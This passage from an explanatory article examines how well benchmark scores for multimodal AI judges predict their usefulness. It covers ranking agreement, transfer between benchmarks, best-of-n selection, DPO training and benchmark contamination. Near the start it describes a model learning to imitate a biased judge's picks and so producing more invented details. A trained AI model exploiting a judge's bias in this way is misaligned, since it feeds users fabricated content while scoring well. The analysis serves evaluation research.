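| The same, after Model A learns to imitate those picks | Under 5% | Nearly 100% |

Judge S has much higher pair accuracy than Judge R because only 9.5% of Model A's pairs contain exactly one response with an invented detail, but it ranks the two models in the wrong order. Judge R's errors affect both models equally, so they shrink Model A's lead without reversing it, and Model A will almost certainly rank first over a few thousand questions. Judge S's errors mostly favour Model B, so adding questions makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

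Selection makes the problem worse. Judge S picks a response with an invented detail whenever at least one of the 16 has one, which has probability 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%. If Model A then learns to write like the picks, more than half of its responses will have invented details, and the next batch of 16 is almost certain to include one. Random errors also make selection less reliable, since the judge often picks a response it overrated by chance. But they don't reward any particular habit, so the model can't learn to exploit them.

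### Agreement on pairs and on rankings

The WildVision results of Hong and colleagues allow a comparison of the first two rows with real judges. The researchers turned each judge's verdicts into Elo ratings, the points system used in chess, and compared the resulting ranking of models with the users' ranking. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. It appears here multiplied by 100:

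| Judge | Pair accuracy, ties excluded | Pair accuracy, ties included | Agreement on the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.1 | 55.3 | 73.3 |
| UFEval | 68.6 | 53.9 | 66.5 |
| Claude 3.5 | 67.3 | 53.3 | 61.2 |
| LLaVA-Critic | 66.0 | 53.0 | 59.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 59.6 | 50.3 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 40.6 | 39.2 | 23.1 |

These models are all older, so how the columns relate is more interesting than the scores themselves. Claude 3.5 leads Qwen2-VL-72B by 7.7 points on pairs but trails it by 4.3 on the ranking.

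Ties may be part of the reason. Claude's lead shrinks to 3.0 points when comparisons that users rated as ties are included, which suggests that Qwen2-VL-72B outputs more ties. A tie is an error if the user picked a winner, but it moves the two models' ratings much less than a wrong winner does. Claude's errors may also favour particular models, as Judge S's do.

However, the reversal is weak evidence on its own. The two tau values mean that Claude ranks 80.6% of model pairs in the same order as users do, and Qwen2-VL-72B ranks 82.8% that way. With 20 models, for example, the difference would be about 4 out of 190 pairs.

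Across all six judges, pair accuracy and ranking agreement have a correlation of 0.94. Without Qwen2-VL-7B, which is far behind on both, the correlation drops to 0.34. Pair accuracy separates the one much weaker judge from the rest, but it is a poor guide to the order of the other five.

### Transfer from one benchmark to another

A judge that improves on one benchmark may get worse on another, or on part of another. Training on FRABench lowered UFEval's accuracy on VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs by 5.1 points, but raised its accuracy on the reasoning pairs from 62.5% to 71.1% and on the general pairs from 45.1% to 46.4%. The macro average rose by 1.6 points, while overall accuracy fell from about 60.1% to 59.5% because most of the pairs are about hallucination.

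Hong and colleagues saw the full drop on hallucination after training on image questions alone. Adding the tasks with generated images raised the reasoning score further, from 68.5% to 71.1%, but did not improve the hallucination score.

Different designs also have different strengths. For *BaseReward*, researchers trained several types of judge on the same preference data, to make the comparison fair. One was a scalar reward model and another was R1-Reward, which writes out its reasoning before it chooses:

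| Benchmark and category | Scalar reward model | R1-Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodal RewardBench, mean of seven categories | 64.5 | 82.2 |
| – Bias | 42.9 | 99.6 |
| – Coding | 49.3 | 79.6 |
| – Mean of the other five | 71.9 | 79.2 |
| VL-RewardBench, mean of three categories | 75.6 | 71.4 |
| – General | 79.8 | 64.8 |
| – Hallucination | 78.4 | 85.7 |
| – Reasoning | 68.6 | 63.8 |

R1-Reward is 17.7 points ahead on Multimodal RewardBench and 4.2 points behind on VL-RewardBench. The bias and coding categories account for 70% of its lead, and VL-RewardBench has neither.

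The bias category is a particularly bad basis for choosing a judge. In the October 2026 paper *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues built judges by adding a probe, one small trained layer, to a vision-language model whose own weights stay fixed. The probe averages the model's internal states over the words of a response and turns the result into a score. They trained it to score a caption from the web above an altered copy that, for example, changes a red fence to a blue one. Of the judges built this way, one using a 2-billion-parameter model scored 99.8% on the bias questions, while one using an 8-billion-parameter model scored 18.7%.

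Li, Fan and colleagues attribute this to response length. The small version tended to score longer responses lower, while the large version tended to score them higher. This category alone puts the small version ahead on Multimodal RewardBench overall, 70.8% to 65.9%. The large version leads by an average of 65.8% to 60.2% across the five categories that are neither bias questions nor short visual questions.

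Two judges can also nearly tie on one benchmark while having different strengths. The same team divided the altered captions by whether CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image, reacted to the change, and trained two 2-billion-parameter probes on different parts. Averaged over the same five categories, the first probe scored 59.7% and the second 60.3%. On VL-RewardBench, the second did better on hallucination pairs (78.4% against 72.0%) and the first did better on reasoning pairs (63.4% against 56.8%). A developer who saw only the five-category average would have had no reason to prefer either, although the second is better suited to checking captions and the first to checking arguments.

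### Choosing the best of eight exam answers

VL-RewardBench (Li et al.) tests whether a judge's accuracy on the benchmark predicts how well it selects responses. Two 7-billion-parameter models each wrote eight answers to every question in MMMU-Pro, a college-level exam set, and each of six judges chose one answer by comparing them in pairs. When GPT-4o chose, the accuracy of LLaVA-OneVision-7B rose from 35.7% to 52.5%. Across the six judges, VL-RewardBench accuracy correlated with the improvement from selection at 0.946 for one answering model and 0.914 for the other.

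These correlations are high, and the test measures something developers care about. But with six judges, the 95% intervals run from about 0.58 to 0.99 and from 0.40 to 0.99. As on WildVision, a few weak judges could produce most of the correlation even if the benchmark can't rank the good judges.

VL-RewardBench also overlaps with the exam, because some of its reasoning pairs come from MMMU-Pro. A judge that can answer these questions itself can choose the response that agrees with its answer, so it will do well on both. The result is therefore convincing for exam questions but less so for captions or advice, which have no single right answer.

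### When the candidates come from another source

A benchmark contains responses from a fixed set of models, whereas a developer wants to choose among responses from their own. Li, Fan and colleagues tested their probes in this situation. They had a 2-billion- and an 8-billion-parameter model each write 16 responses to every prompt. One set of prompts had 500 hard questions about everyday photos, written by Claude. The table shows how often the chosen answer was correct, beside each selector's VL-RewardBench accuracy:

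| Selector | VL-RewardBench | Answers from the 2B model | Answers from the 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection, one answer | – | 68.4 | 64.8 |
| Most common answer | – | 73.6 | 66.8 |
| Untrained 2B judge | 56.9 | 71.4 | 76.0 |
| 2B probe | 67.9 | 74.2 | 77.6 |
| 8B probe | 68.2 | 76.2 | 74.0 |
| Perfect selection | – | 94.0 | 88.4 |

The untrained judge picks the response whose words have the highest probability under the 2-billion-parameter model. It scores 11 points below the 2B probe on VL-RewardBench but only 1.6 points below it at selecting the 8B model's answers, and the smaller gap could be due to chance. The two probes score nearly the same on the benchmark. Which of them selects better depends on which model wrote the answers, but with 500 questions, these differences of 2.0 and 3.6 points may also be due to chance.

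How much a judge helps depends largely on the mistakes in the candidates. The 8B model often repeats the same wrong answer, and its most common answer was wrong on 32% of the questions, so a judge has many errors to correct. On two exam sets, MathVista and MMMU, the most common answer was usually right, and choosing it beat the probe by 1.4 to 3.8 points. A developer whose model's most common answer is usually right might not need a judge. A benchmark score can't show whether this is the case, because it depends on the developer's model.

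With captions, there is no common answer to choose instead, so Li, Fan and colleagues counted how many of the selected captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the picture. By this measure, the captions chosen by the probes were no better than a single caption taken without selection. Yet when the researchers planted one error in a copy of a caption, every judge they tested scored the original above the copy at least 93% of the time. Finding the most truthful of 16 separate captions is evidently much harder than telling a caption from a copy with one planted error.

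They then retrained the 2B probe on responses from the models it would be judging. A program checked the captions for objects that weren't in the picture, and answer keys identified the correct answers to questions. This gave 3,462 pairs, each with a verified success and a verified failure on the same prompt. Here are the averages over two sets of photos and both caption-writing models:

| Selector | VL-RewardBench | Chosen captions with an absent object |
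|---|---|---|
| No selection, one caption | – | 37.1% |
| 8B probe | 68.2% | 39.7% |
| 2B probe, retrained | 61.5% | 32.1% |
| Perfect selection | – | 7.7% |

The retrained probe scored lowest of the three probes on VL-RewardBench but was the only one that reduced hallucination. When the researchers left one of the two photo sets out of its training, it still reduced hallucination on that set by 4.1 points. They attribute the contrast between its benchmark score and its effect on hallucination to the benchmark comparing responses from other models, while the new training pairs compare this model's own successes with its failures.

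The same kind of program supplied the training labels and measured the result, and it counts only certain objects. A caption could score well by mentioning fewer things, or by making errors the program doesn't count, such as wrong colours. The researchers therefore claim only that the captions mention fewer absent objects, not that they are more accurate overall. The drop of 5.1 points is still well outside its margin of error, and someone choosing by benchmark score would have rejected the probe that achieved it.

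This does not necessarily contradict the high correlations on MMMU-Pro. The judges in the original VL-RewardBench comparison scored between 33.9% and 62.5%, and gaps that wide probably reflect large differences in ability. The probes in the table are less than 7 points apart. Li, Fan and colleagues also report that a very low score did predict poor selection in one case. They trained a probe to prefer human captions to the model's own. It scored 36.0% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance, and chose captions that mentioned more absent objects than randomly selected captions did.

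The paper advises developers to test a judge on how well it picks the best response from their own model. For the parking-sign question, a developer would sample 16 answers from the model that drivers will use, mark them against the sign, and check whether the judge picks a correct one. The developer would learn more from a few hundred such questions than from a 3-point lead on a public benchmark.

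### Training a model on the judge's choices

Training has a further complication, which is that a model may improve even if the judge contributes nothing. Li, Fan and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter model with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that makes preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. One version used the 8B probe's favourite and least favourite response to each prompt, one used the verified pairs, and one used pairs in which the "preferred" response was chosen at random:

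| Training pairs | Captions with an absent object | Absent objects per 100 mentioned | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 8.3 | 245 |
| Chosen by the 8B probe | 39.0% | 7.9 | 228 |
| Verified | 41.4% | 7.3 | 242 |
| Random | 41.2% | 8.2 | 245 |

The probe's pairs work best by the first measure, but they also made the captions 7% shorter, and a shorter caption has fewer chances to mention something absent. The verified pairs work best per object mentioned. Random pairs achieved more than half of the probe's improvement on the first measure and almost none on the second. Without the random pairs as a control, a developer could have credited the judge with all of the improvement on the first measure.

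BaseReward reports consistent gains across perception, reasoning and conversation when its judge supplies the reward. Chen and colleagues report fewer hallucinations after DPO on pairs built with VL-MDR. These results show that the judges can be useful in training. To learn whether a higher benchmark score makes a judge more useful, researchers would need to train the same model with several judges of different accuracy. Li, Fan and colleagues cite earlier work on text, which found that models trained with similarly accurate judges can perform quite differently.

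### How scores have moved since publication

When Li and colleagues published VL-RewardBench in November 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o led with macro averages of 62.5% and 62.4%. In the comparison that Chen and colleagues published in April 2026, the top two are specialised judges with 7 billion parameters:

| Judge | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall | Macro average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
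| VL-MDR | 71.27 | 75.17 | 69.09 | 73.06 | 71.84 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 77.35 | 72.50 | 65.62 | 71.45 | 71.82 |
| Skywork-VL-Reward | 65.75 | 79.84 | 60.88 | 72.98 | 68.82 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.08 | 70.70 | 60.81 | 66.31 | 66.53 |

Some judges have scored higher. The scalar model in the BaseReward experiments had already reached 75.6% in September 2025, and M-Judger's developers report 80.8%. The general models in the April table all date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the table doesn't show how today's general models would score.

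The benchmark no longer separates the judges at the top of that table. The leading macro averages differ by 0.02 points, and VL-MDR's overall lead over Skywork-VL-Reward amounts to one pair out of 1,250. The category scores are more informative. Skywork-VL-Reward is 7 points ahead of UnifiedReward-Think on hallucination and nearly 12 behind on general questions, so the choice between those two should depend on the task.

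Even at publication, overall scores on Multimodal RewardBench didn't separate the best judges. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 72.0% and GPT-4o 71.5%, a gap within the margin of error of about 1.7 points for a difference. But Yasunaga and colleagues found that Claude led Gemini by 9.6 points on coding and trailed it by 17.7 on bias. Scores on this benchmark have also risen. In the BaseReward comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best of the judges tested at launch, averages 71.9% over the seven categories, while R1-Reward reaches 82.2%.

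It is hard to say how much of the rise in VL-RewardBench scores is progress, because papers use different test procedures. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 19.1% on the hallucination pairs in the original paper and 62.8% in the tests by Hong and colleagues. GPT-4o's macro average was 62.4% in the first and 68.8% in the second. That 6.4-point difference is more than two thirds of the apparent progress between the benchmark's launch and April 2026.

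Some judge models were also trained on questions that appear in the benchmark. Li, Fan and colleagues found that 326 of the 1,247 VL-RewardBench pairs they used overlap with the RLAIF-V dataset. Models trained on RLAIF-V scored 80% on those pairs, while models that weren't trained on them scored 60% to 64%. One model trained on RLAIF-V scored 73.5% on the whole benchmark, ahead of a probe trained on altered captions, which scored 70.9%. When the overlapping pairs were removed, the probe scored higher, with 74.7% to the model's 72.7%.

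VL-MDR's training pool includes RLAIF-V and three other datasets from which VL-RewardBench draws its pairs. Unless VL-MDR's developers removed the shared items, this overlap may make its VL-RewardBench score too high. Anyone comparing new judges on VL-RewardBench should use the same procedure for every judge and report results on the overlapping pairs separately.
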